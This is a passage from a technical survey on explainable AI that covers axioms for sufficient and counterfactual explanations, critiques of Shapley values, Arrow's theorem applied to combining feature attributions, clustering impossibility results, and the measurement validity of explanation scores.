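The full table gives the beach for that day, so "climbing" is wrong as a reason for the mountain, but the sample doesn't show this.

Amgoud and colleagues find five minimal incompatible sets, and irreducibility or a variant of it appears in four. Two of these four concern growing samples. Adding the hot day with the climber to the sample invalidates "climbing" as an explanation of the mountain, and "mild and climbing" replaces it. An irreducible method therefore cannot guarantee that more data will only add explanations, or that it will only remove them. The other two sets involve completeness, which here means including every valid explanation. A complete method has to include both "climbing" and "hot" in the example above, so it can't be coherent. It can't be irreducible either, because a valid explanation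 remains valid when one adds a superfluous value from the same case.

Only the methods that Amgoud and colleagues call coherent explainers always give an explanation, use values from the case and stay coherent. Such a method chooses explanations for the whole sample at once so that they cover every case and no two clash. The simplest returns the entire case as its own explanation, which is useless. A second, the irrefutable explainer, keeps the valid explanations that clash with no other valid explanation. A third fits a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample, then gives sufficient reasons for the tree's decisions.

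They compare these methods on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. The shortest valid explanations are "gives milk" for why an antelope is a mammal and "has feathers" for why a crow is a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the two explanations would clash if one did. The irrefutable explainer avoids the clash, but its explanation of the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features, and dropping any one would make it refutable. The decision tree needs only "gives milk" for the antelope, and "has feathers and gives no milk" for the crow.

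The tree's explanation is short because the tree tests for milk first, which is an arbitrary choice. A tree that tested for feathers first would fit the mammals and birds in the data equally well, but the antelope would get the longer explanation instead. Neither tree shows how the original model would classify an animal with both features. Coherent explanations do not contradict one another, but they can still be wrong about the model outside the sample.

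Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility, because laws increasingly require that everyone get an explanation and contradictory explanations are a sign of error. But an explanation with 14 features may help a user little more than no explanation at all.

### Nine axioms for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations answer a different question, namely what would have led to another decision. Amgoud and Cooper propose nine axioms for them:

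| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | Explanations contain only values that the input has |
| Coreness | Explanations contain only core values of the decision |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly the listed features, in any way, changes the decision |
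| Novelty | Explanations contain only values that the input lacks |
| Strong validity | Every input with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | Giving this input the listed values changes its decision |

Seven sets of these axioms are incompatible. Each contains success, together with one of the following:

1. Non-triviality and coreness
2. Feasibility and sceptical validity
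3. Novelty and strong validity
4. Non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
5. Feasibility and weak validity
6. Non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
7. Non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

Every set must include Success, because a method that never returns an explanation satisfies the other eight axioms. The conflicts in sets 4 and 5 follow almost directly from the definitions, because no value is both present in the input and absent from it, and giving an input values it already has changes nothing.

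The friend example proves that the properties in set 6 conflict. A mild day with a climber and a freezing day with a skier both lead to the mountain, so equivalence requires them to have the same explanations. Success requires at least one explanation, and since both days share it, feasibility requires its values to appear in both. The two days have no values in common, so the explanation must be empty, which non-triviality forbids.

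It also proves set 2. Take a freezing day with a reader, which leads to the cinema. By feasibility, there are only four possible explanations, and each fails sceptical validity:

- The empty explanation changes nothing.
- "Freezing" fails because a mild day with a reader also leads to the cinema.
- "Reading" fails because a freezing day with a climber does too.
- "Freezing and reading" fails because a mild day with a skier does too.

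This second conflict disappears if every feature has only two values, because there is then only one way to change a given set of features. If another input gets a different decision, the features in which it differs from the actual input are always a valid explanation, since changing exactly those features must produce that other input.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper also prove that certain groups of axioms correspond exactly to five families of method. They call values a "sufficient reason" when those values lead to a different decision, which can confuse readers of the earlier papers. We call these sufficient reasons *against* the decision. The last column of the table lists the minimal explanations for the mild day with the climber, which led to the mountain.

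| Family | Defining axioms | Can it always answer? | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | No | None |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | No | "Mild"; "climbing" |
| Global sufficient against | Strong validity | Yes | "Hot"; "reading"; "mild and skiing"; "freezing and climbing" |
| Sceptical sufficient against | Novelty, strong validity | No | "Hot"; "reading" |
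| Credulous sufficient against | Novelty, weak validity | Yes | "Hot"; "reading"; "freezing"; "skiing" |

"Freezing" appears only in the last row because it works for this friend but not for everyone, since a freezing day with a skier leads to the mountain. The sceptical family may provide no explanation. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a high income and a permanent job, and an applicant has only the job. "High income" fails because it does not guarantee approval for everyone, and "high income and permanent job" fails because it includes a value the applicant already has.

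Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers belong to the credulous family. They look for the nearest input with a different decision, and differ mainly in whether they measure distance by the number of changed features or by the size of the changes. For example, "You would have been approved with an income of $35,000" is true for Alice, who has $20,000 saved, but not for someone with no savings. The family is popular because it always has an answer and because checking an answer takes a single run of the model, whereas checking a global sufficient reason is intractable in general. However, there may be no answer if the method may suggest only changes that the person can make.

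Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. For example, the single reason "it was mild" covers both a change to hot and a change to freezing. That advantage largely disappears for features such as income. For Alice's income to be a local necessary reason for her refusal, every other income, including lower ones, would have to get her approved. Dividing incomes into "under $35,000" and "at least $35,000" would make "under $35,000" a necessary reason for her. But the right threshold depends on her savings, so other applicants would need different thresholds.

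### Shapley values and logical relevance

Sufficient reasons also provide a test for feature attributions. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason for it, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

Their main example has four yes-or-no features and works like an alarm that sounds if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors detects movement. When the alarm is armed and all three sensors are quiet, it doesn't sound. The quiet sensors guarantee this whether or not the alarm is armed, so they form the only minimal sufficient reason, and "armed" is irrelevant. Yet if all 16 inputs are equally likely, "armed" has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.172 compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

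They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. The 61.7% figure overstates how common the problem is, because one such input is enough for a function to count. Counted by input, it happened in 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in only 0.16%. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported similar results.

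Relevant features can also get a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a switch selects which of two sensors controls a lamp, and both sensors are on. If we know only that the selected sensor is on, learning the switch position raises the expected output. If we know only that the other sensor is on, learning the switch position lowers the expected output by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the switch gets a value of zero. The switch is still relevant, because its position and the state of the selected sensor together form a minimal sufficient reason for the lamp being on. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant feature has a value of zero.

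Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the use of Shapley values in explainability is "fundamentally flawed". But a Shapley value measures how much a feature's value shifts the average output, while relevance concerns what guarantees the actual output. Learning that the alarm is armed doubles the probability that it sounds, from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive Shapley value is correct, even though arming an alarm does nothing to guarantee silence. The example doesn't violate any of Shapley's axioms, since "armed" changes the earnings of most coalitions and so is not a null player. The criticism still applies to anyone who reads a SHAP ranking as a list of the main reasons for a decision, as many people do.

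### Changing the game

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, take a more moderate position, keeping Shapley's formula but blaming the game that SHAP uses. One of their examples is a model with two binary features. It outputs 1 when x₁ = 1; when x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output, but SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂.

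In their new game, a coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees that the output stays the same, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. With a tolerance below 0.5, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the silent alarm, the new game is the unanimity game for the three sensors, so each sensor gets 1/3 and "armed" gets 0.

A feature's score in this game is the share of all orderings of the features in which adding that feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Political scientists measure voting power the same way, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. The score is therefore zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

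The repair discards much of what SHAP measures. For any classifier, the scores sum to 1 regardless of the gap between the model's output and its average, so they no longer satisfy additive completeness for that output. A set of features that guarantees the decision for all but one input in a million also gets no credit. Alice's income alone doesn't guarantee her refusal, because very large savings would get her approved, and her savings alone don't guarantee it either, so each feature gets 1/2. An applicant with the same income and only $1,000 saved would get the same scores, even though savings would be by far the larger shortfall.

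Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute, even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. They therefore offer a faster version that runs the usual SHAP software on a modified model, which outputs 1 if the original model's decision is the same as for the explained input and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the faster version never did. But those trees had more than two possible outputs. For a yes-or-no model, the modification can change only the signs of the exact Shapley values, so "armed" would still rank first for the silent alarm.

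## What does Arrow's theorem imply for combining explanations?

For the silent alarm, SHAP ranks "armed" first, while the only minimal sufficient reason leaves it out. Someone who runs several explanation methods often gets conflicting answers and may want to combine them by a vote or an average. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Several of those conditions don't suit explanations, and the theorem limits combined explanations only where the conditions do.

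### How much do methods and scores disagree?

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022 and compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the comparison on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and also found disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, sometimes differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

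Some of this disagreement is harmless. Sarpong and Commey point out that plain gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be strange. Alice's slopes (1, 1) and contributions (−1, −1) differ in this way, and averaging them would be a mistake. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and treat interactions, and looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree.

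Scores for explanations also conflict. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness scores did not correlate with the others. The LATEC benchmark applied 20 scores to 17 methods, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites it as evidence that conflicting scores make rankings of methods unreliable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a plainly incorrect attribution that can beat leading methods on existing scores.

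### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered voters who each rank the same alternatives, and a rule that turns their rankings into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
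3. Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result always follows.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter orders x and y.

With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five. For explanations, the voters and alternatives could be any of these:

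| Voters | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods | Features | One ranking of features for a prediction |
| Retrained models | Features | One ranking of features for a training procedure |
| Scores | Explanation methods | One ranking of methods |

Majority voting violates the second condition. Suppose three methods rank three features a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two methods put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. The majority ranking is a cycle, so it has no top feature.

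Other rules run into trouble as well. A short proof is possible if we also require the rule to treat all methods alike and all features alike. By independence, the rule must then handle every two-to-one split in the same way, and it has three options:

1. The majority wins. The rankings above then produce a cycle.
2. The minority wins. They produce the same cycle in reverse.
3. The two features tie. Now suppose the rankings are a-b-c, a-b-c and c-a-b. The methods split two to one on a and c, and on b and c, so a ties with c and c ties with b. Therefore a ties with b. But every method ranks a above b, so weak Pareto is violated.

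Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it also covers rules that give some methods more weight than others, provided that none is a dictator.

### Do all patterns of disagreement occur?

If three methods ranked three features at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (one in 18) would give a majority cycle. Real methods and scores are not random, so cycles could be rarer. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's first condition is inappropriate for moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way. Likewise, a score can rank fixed explanations of a fixed model in only one way. But software that combines explanations has to work for models its developers have never seen, and even a single comparison can contain a cycle.

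*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often majority voting fails to give a proper ranking when several scores rank language models. It used a benchmark with 57 subjects and six scores, four of which were versions of accuracy. Majority voting gave a proper ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It never failed with three accuracy scores, but it failed in 19% of cases with one accuracy score and two efficiency scores. A search across accuracy and efficiency scores found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Explanation scores that are uncorrelated with one another may well behave more like the mix of accuracy and efficiency scores than like the accuracy scores alone.

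Majority cycles cannot occur if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the farther they are from it on either side. Suppose three explanations of the same prediction use 1, 5 and 20 features. A sparsity score ranks them 1-5-20, a fidelity score ranks them 20-5-1, and a test of how well users understand them ranks them 5-20-1. The explanation with five features beats each of the others by two to one, and the majority ranking is 5-20-1. When rankings are single-peaked, the middle one of any three alternatives never comes last among the three. In the cycle above, each feature comes last once, so none can be the middle one.

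When the majority ranking contains a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one alternative beats all the others. If none does, they report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Among 80 datasets from another benchmark, 40 gave a full ranking and 21 more gave a single winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, this group was smaller than the full set of alternatives.

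Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) reduce disagreement by changing the model instead. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, they add a term to the training loss that penalises differences between two attribution methods' explanations, and find a trade-off between agreement and the model's performance.

### Should irrelevant features be ignored?

Borda counting gives each feature points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. It never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose two methods rank income above savings and a third does the reverse. With two points for first place and one for second, income wins by 5 to 4. The lender then adds job tenure and postcode to the list. The first two methods rank the four features income, savings, tenure, postcode, and the third ranks them savings, tenure, postcode, income. With four points for first place, savings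 now wins by 10 to 9, although each method still ranks income and savings in the same order as before.

This may be justified. The third method ranks two features between savings and income, which may mean it finds a large difference between savings and income. Independence forbids a rule from using that information. But the gap in rank may also just reflect which features the lender chose to list, and we can't tell which is the case from the rankings alone.

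Benchmarks have the same problem. On one subject, Gordienko and colleagues found that adding a sixteenth language model, Llama-2, reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5 under Borda counting. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Someone could therefore raise a favoured method's rank in a benchmark of explanation methods by entering a weak competitor.

### Averaging attributions

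Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Attributions often do have a common unit, the unit of the model's output. Suppose three methods use the same baseline and divide nine points among three features:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Method 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Method 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

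The three methods' rankings form the same cycle as before, but the averages rank a first, c second and b third. Averaging works for any numbers, never produces a cycle, and compares two features using only their own attributions. It respects unanimity if features are ranked by signed attribution, and no method is a dictator. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the average uses information that the rankings leave out.

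However, people usually rank features by absolute size, and then averaging can violate weak Pareto. Suppose one method gives +3 to income and +1 to savings, while another gives −3 and +1. Both rank income first, but the averages are 0 and 1, so averaging ranks savings first. Averaging the absolute values avoids this, but the results no longer satisfy additive completeness.

An average also satisfies only some of the axioms that justified the original methods. The average of Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients is still additively complete and linear. But for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), it attributes 175 to x₁ and 41 to x₂, which violates proportionality, the main advantage of Integrated Gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3, raising x₁ from 2.9 to 3.1 lowers its average attribution from about 2.2 to 0.75, which violates demand monotonicity, the main advantage of Baseline Shapley.

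It may still be more accurate. Bhatt, Weller and Moura discussed combining attributions in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), and *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) is a more recent proposal that uses ranks. For infidelity, simple algebra shows when averaging helps:

infidelity of the average = average infidelity − average squared disagreement

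Here disagreement is the difference between one method's predicted change in output and the mean prediction of all the methods. The error of the averaged explanation is therefore never larger than the methods' average error, and averaging helps most when the methods' errors point in opposite directions. In the loan model, whose slopes are (1, 1), averaging (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) gives exactly the right slopes. Averaging (1.2, 1) and (1.4, 1) gives (1.3, 1), which is less accurate than (1.2, 1) alone.

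### Scores without a common unit

Averages of unlike scores depend on arbitrary units. Suppose one explanation has an infidelity of 0.4 and names two features, and another has an infidelity of 0.1 and names four. Lower is better on both measures, so if we add the numbers, the first wins with a total of 2.4 against 4.1. If the lender then multiplies all its credit scores by ten, infidelity rises a hundredfold because it squares the errors. The totals become 42 and 14, and the second explanation wins.

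The economist Amartya Sen proved that numerical preferences avoid Arrow's impossibility only if they can be compared between voters. *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) applies a similar argument to algorithms that learn from several sources of data, such as different hospitals. The only algorithm that meets Muandet's conditions minimises the error on a single source. He attributes this to the lack of comparability between sources, but his independence condition already prevents the algorithm from using anything except the order of the errors. Sen's result is therefore better support for the point about units.

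When we rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 over the methods in a benchmark so that the scores look comparable, the results depend on the best and worst methods included. Adding another method can therefore reverse the order of two existing ones in the combined ranking, as with Borda counting.

A more promising option is to grade each method on each score, for instance as "worse than random attributions", "about the same" or "better", and rank methods by their median grade. With an odd number of scores, this meets all five of Arrow's conditions, adapted from rankings to grades. But the grades must mean the same thing for every score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns if voters (here, the scores) can have very different thresholds for awarding grades.

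### Does every method deserve a vote?

A dictator is objectionable among human voters because people have a right to an equal say, which explanation methods and scores do not have. Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicting faithfulness scores often test different claims about the model, and that the choice between them should depend on the setting. If one score tests exactly what a user needs to know, it is sensible to use that score alone, even though this makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense.

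Giving each method an equal vote can also give one approach too much weight. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so if they use the same game and estimate its values well, they will outvote LIME whenever the two approaches differ. Unanimity also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. This is reasonable, but methods can share a mistake, as in the language-model experiments where their agreement did not predict causal effects.

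*WISCA* (2025) shows how a poorly trained model can affect a vote. It combines explanations from several models and checks whether the features known to matter rank highest. Voting did badly on three datasets where one of the models had trained poorly. A weighted consensus usually did better than either voting or a plain average.

### Comparison with the ranking theorem

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measured how closely similarly accurate models for understanding street scenes agree on how to rank features. The coefficient of agreement, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement, averaged 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another. If features are interchangeable, retrained models can rank them in any order, so Arrow's assumption of an unrestricted domain is more plausible here than for scores.

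The theorem that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and total resembles Arrow's, and Caraker and colleagues tried to derive both from one general theorem. In their framework, each voter or model has its own ranking, and a rule produces a common one. In Arrow's theorem, the common ranking can depend on all the voters' rankings, and the difficult part is to prove that the impossibility persists anyway. A stable feature ranking cannot depend on the models at all, so the feature-ranking theorem has no such difficulty. Caraker and colleagues conclude that any theorem covering both would be a one-line observation.

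They suggest, without developing the idea, that Sen's paradox of the liberal may be a closer analogy. In that paradox, each person has the right to decide certain matters, and these rights conflict with weak Pareto. The analogous right would be for each model to determine how its features rank.

Methods that combine retrained models do fit Arrow's framework, and they escape the theorem in different ways. DASH averages SHAP values, so it uses more than rankings. The partial order of Laberge and colleagues uses only rankings but can leave pairs undecided, because any acceptable model can veto a relation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if ties need not be transitive, so that a can tie with b and b with c while a beats c, Arrow's other conditions allow only rules in which every member of some group has a veto. In the partial order, that group contains all the acceptable models.

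### Combining sufficient reasons

Majority voting can also produce contradictions when explanations consist of claims instead of feature rankings. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives the example of a court that must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only that there was a contract, the second accepts only the breach, and the third accepts both. Two of the three therefore rule against the plaintiff, even though a majority accepts each fact. Similarly, a majority vote among three explanation methods could conclude that income mattered, that savings mattered, and that they did not both matter.

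Slavkovik stresses that impossibility results do not rule out aggregation. They leave many imperfect rules to choose from. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, study three such rules for turning all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision, which they call abductive explanations, into one score per feature:

- The Holler–Packel index counts the reasons that contain the feature.
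- The Deegan–Packel index gives each reason one point and splits it equally among the reason's features.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has large savings, or who has a steady job and either a high income or a guarantor. An applicant with all four has three minimal sufficient reasons for approval: large savings, a steady job with a high income, and a steady job with a guarantor.

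| | Job | Income | Guarantor | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first index ranks the job highest, the third ranks savings highest, and the second ties them. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its own axioms. These proofs support the indices less than they seem to, because the answer is partly built into the axioms. For example, the Holler–Packel axioms require the scores to add up to the total that the Holler–Packel index gives.

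They also prove that the scores cannot always sum to 1 if a feature in no reason must get zero and a feature's score may depend only on the reasons that contain it. If a lender looks only at savings, savings must get 1 because every other feature gets zero. Suppose a second lender approves anyone with large savings or a good credit history, and an applicant has both. Savings still appears in exactly one reason, on its own, so it must still get 1. By the same argument, credit history gets 1, and the total is 2. The scores of Létoffé and colleagues do sum to 1, but only because the score for savings falls to 1/2 when credit history becomes a second sufficient reason.

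Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on models built to hide their use of race from LIME or SHAP. On the COMPAS data, LIME never placed race among the top three features of the model designed to fool it, while the three indices placed it first for 85% to 92% of people. On the model designed to fool SHAP, SHAP placed race first for 42% of people, while the indices did so for at least 87%. Features could tie for first, and on both models the responsibility index also put each of two decoy features first about 60% of the time. Computing the indices requires a list of every minimal sufficient reason, and finding even one is intractable for most common types of model.

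## What would make an explanation score a valid measurement?

Averaging scores, or voting on them, helps only if each score measures something. The review *Unifying VXAI* found more than 400 scores for explanations in 362 sources and sorted them into 41 kinds. Such scores are easy to compute, but it is harder to establish which comparisons between them are meaningful and whether a score named after fidelity tracks fidelity.

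### Scale types

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying scales by the changes that lose no information. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed the idea into a mathematical theory, representational measurement, in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). In this theory, one starts with comparisons between things, such as "this rod is longer than that one", and works out which numbers reproduce them. If two sets of numbers reproduce the comparisons equally well, a claim that is true for only one set is about the choice of numbers, not the things being measured.

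| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Places in a race | Which is higher |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Also differences and means |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | Also ratios |

Suppose a fidelity score gives method A 0.9 on one input and 0.1 on another, and gives method B 0.4 and 0.5. A has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.45. Taking square roots keeps all four numbers in the same order, but B now has the higher mean, 0.67 against 0.63. If the score only ranks explanations by faithfulness, the square roots are as valid as the original numbers, so we can't use the means to decide which method is more faithful overall. A still does better on the first input and B on the second.

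The same thing can happen with infidelity, which averages squared errors. Some might prefer to report its square root for each input, which is in the same units as the model's output. If the four numbers are infidelities, so that lower is better, B has the lower average before taking roots and A has the lower average afterwards. Both averages are meaningful as statements about errors, but neither establishes that one method is more faithful on average, because nothing shows whether equal steps in squared error, or in its root, are equal steps in fidelity.

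Length has a ratio scale because rods can be laid end to end, and fidelity has no obvious counterpart. An interval scale would require comparing differences, such as whether explanation B improves on A by more than D improves on C, and these comparisons would have to be consistent with one another. It is simpler to score something that already has a unit, such as the share of refused applicants for whom the explanation's advice fails. An average of 10% then means that one refused applicant in ten gets bad advice.

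### The clustering precedent

Clustering methods sort points into groups using the distances between them. Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), proved that no method has all three of these properties:

1. Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
2. Richness: every way of dividing the points into clusters is the result for some set of distances.
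3. Consistency: the clusters stay the same if distances within clusters shrink and distances between clusters grow.

A short proof uses the clustering in which every point is alone. Richness guarantees that some distances d produce it and other distances d′ produce a different clustering. Multiplying d′ by a large enough number makes every distance exceed its counterpart in d, and scale invariance means this doesn't change the clustering d′ produces. But going from d to the scaled distances only moves separate clusters further apart, so consistency requires every point to still be alone, which is a contradiction. Kleinberg also showed that any two of the three properties are compatible.

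*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) restates the axioms for scores that rate a clustering. Consistency now requires only that a clustering's score never gets worse when the distances within its clusters shrink and the distances between them grow. Richness requires that every clustering, except the two trivial ones in which every point is alone or all points are together, gets the best score for some set of distances.

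These axioms are compatible, as a simplified version of one of Ackerman and Ben-David's scores shows. It divides the largest distance within any cluster by the smallest distance between clusters, and lower is better. Changing the units doesn't affect the ratio. Shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them never raises the score. For any non-trivial clustering, setting distances to 1 within clusters and 10 between them gives that clustering a score of 0.1, while every other non-trivial clustering scores at least 1. Ackerman and Ben-David's proof uses a different score, Relative Margin, which as defined violates consistency for some badly chosen clusters, but the theorem still holds because other scores satisfy the axioms.

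The conflict disappears for scores because, after the distances change, the old clustering can keep its score while another now scores higher. A method must return one clustering, so it has to choose between them. Software that always returns the highest-scoring clustering is therefore a method, and with four or more points it must violate Kleinberg's version of consistency. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) mentions other ways around the theorem, including restricting the data and using the axioms to classify methods instead of to judge them.

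Some conflicts about explanations also seem to be conflicts only between properties of methods. On the photo website, a method that names one direction must switch abruptly between "darker" and "lighter" at some point. A score based on the gain from each direction changes smoothly and is equal for both directions at that point. Similarly, if the score for a ranking of income and savings is the share of retrained models that agree with it, both orders can score 50%.

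To turn such examples into a theorem, someone would have to restate each requirement on methods as a requirement on scores, then give an example of a score that meets them all for the models used in the impossibility proofs. The requirements must also rule out trivial scores, because a score that gives every explanation the same value is perfectly smooth and stable. In clustering, the richness axiom rules out such a score. A counterpart here would require every possible explanation to be the best one for some model.

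Some conflicts would remain. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked the two explanations of Bob's approval in opposite orders, so no single score can match both rankings.

### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast height, which a ruler measures directly, with socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from evidence such as income and education. They call a property that has to be inferred a construct. Fidelity is also a construct, since nobody can measure it directly from a model.

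A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who received 6 points out of 100 from a statistical model one year and 96 the next, a change that is hard to believe for someone with 26 years of teaching experience. Averaging many measurements removes random error but not bias. For example, men on dating websites tend to overstate their height, and averaging more of their profiles won't correct that.

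Construct validity concerns whether the numbers measure the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also applies to language models that act as judges. For a fidelity score they become these questions:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the grades look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover all of fidelity and nothing else? |
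| Convergent validity | Does it agree with fidelity scores of established validity? |
| Discriminant validity | Is it free of unrelated properties, such as sparsity? |
| Predictive validity | Do better grades go with things that fidelity should help with, such as predicting the model? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the grades support what we have good reason to believe about fidelity? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the grades? |

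Agreement between scores is limited evidence that they are valid, because they can all miss the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a crime-risk score based on arrests will correlate with other scores based on arrests, although all of them miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Fidelity scores that all replace features with zero could likewise share a flaw.

They also argue that disputes about formulas for fairness are often disputes about what fairness is. Likewise, testing cannot show whether users should want slopes or contributions.

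In 2023 it was still common to doubt that anyone could test whether a fidelity score was valid. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, explained a small image network with three attribution methods and found that plain gradients ranked first on one fidelity score and last on another. They argued that nobody could tell which score was right, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a neural network. Their framework, MetaQuantus, therefore tests scores without using a correct explanation. It checks that a score barely changes after small changes to the input or the network that leave the prediction intact, and that it changes a lot after disruptive ones.

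These tests catch some bad scores, but a score could pass both and still measure sparsity. Later studies made more progress because researchers can know that an explanation has become worse without knowing which explanation is perfect.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score tests a ranking of features. It replaces features with baseline values one at a time, from the top-ranked down, and averages the model's output over the steps. A lower score is better, because removing the important features first should make the output fall quickly. The insertion score starts from an input containing only baseline values and restores the top-ranked features first, so a higher score is better.

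The model 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). If deletion sets a feature to zero, deleting x₂ first lowers the output to 3 and deleting x₁ first lowers it to 5, so ranking x₂ first scores better. If deletion instead subtracts 0.5 from a feature, deleting x₁ first lowers the output to 6.5 and deleting x₂ first lowers it to 7.5, so ranking x₁ first scores better.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best explanation method for a linear model depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients is among the optimal methods. With uniform noise between 0 and 1, the paper names plain gradients and SmoothGrad as optimal. It states the second result for noise added to the features, but the result holds only if the noise is subtracted, since adding to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The best method still depends on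 the baseline, which matches earlier results by Han and colleagues.

They then ranked more than 15 attribution methods for ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using 11 baselines that included noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed so much with the baseline that somebody could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

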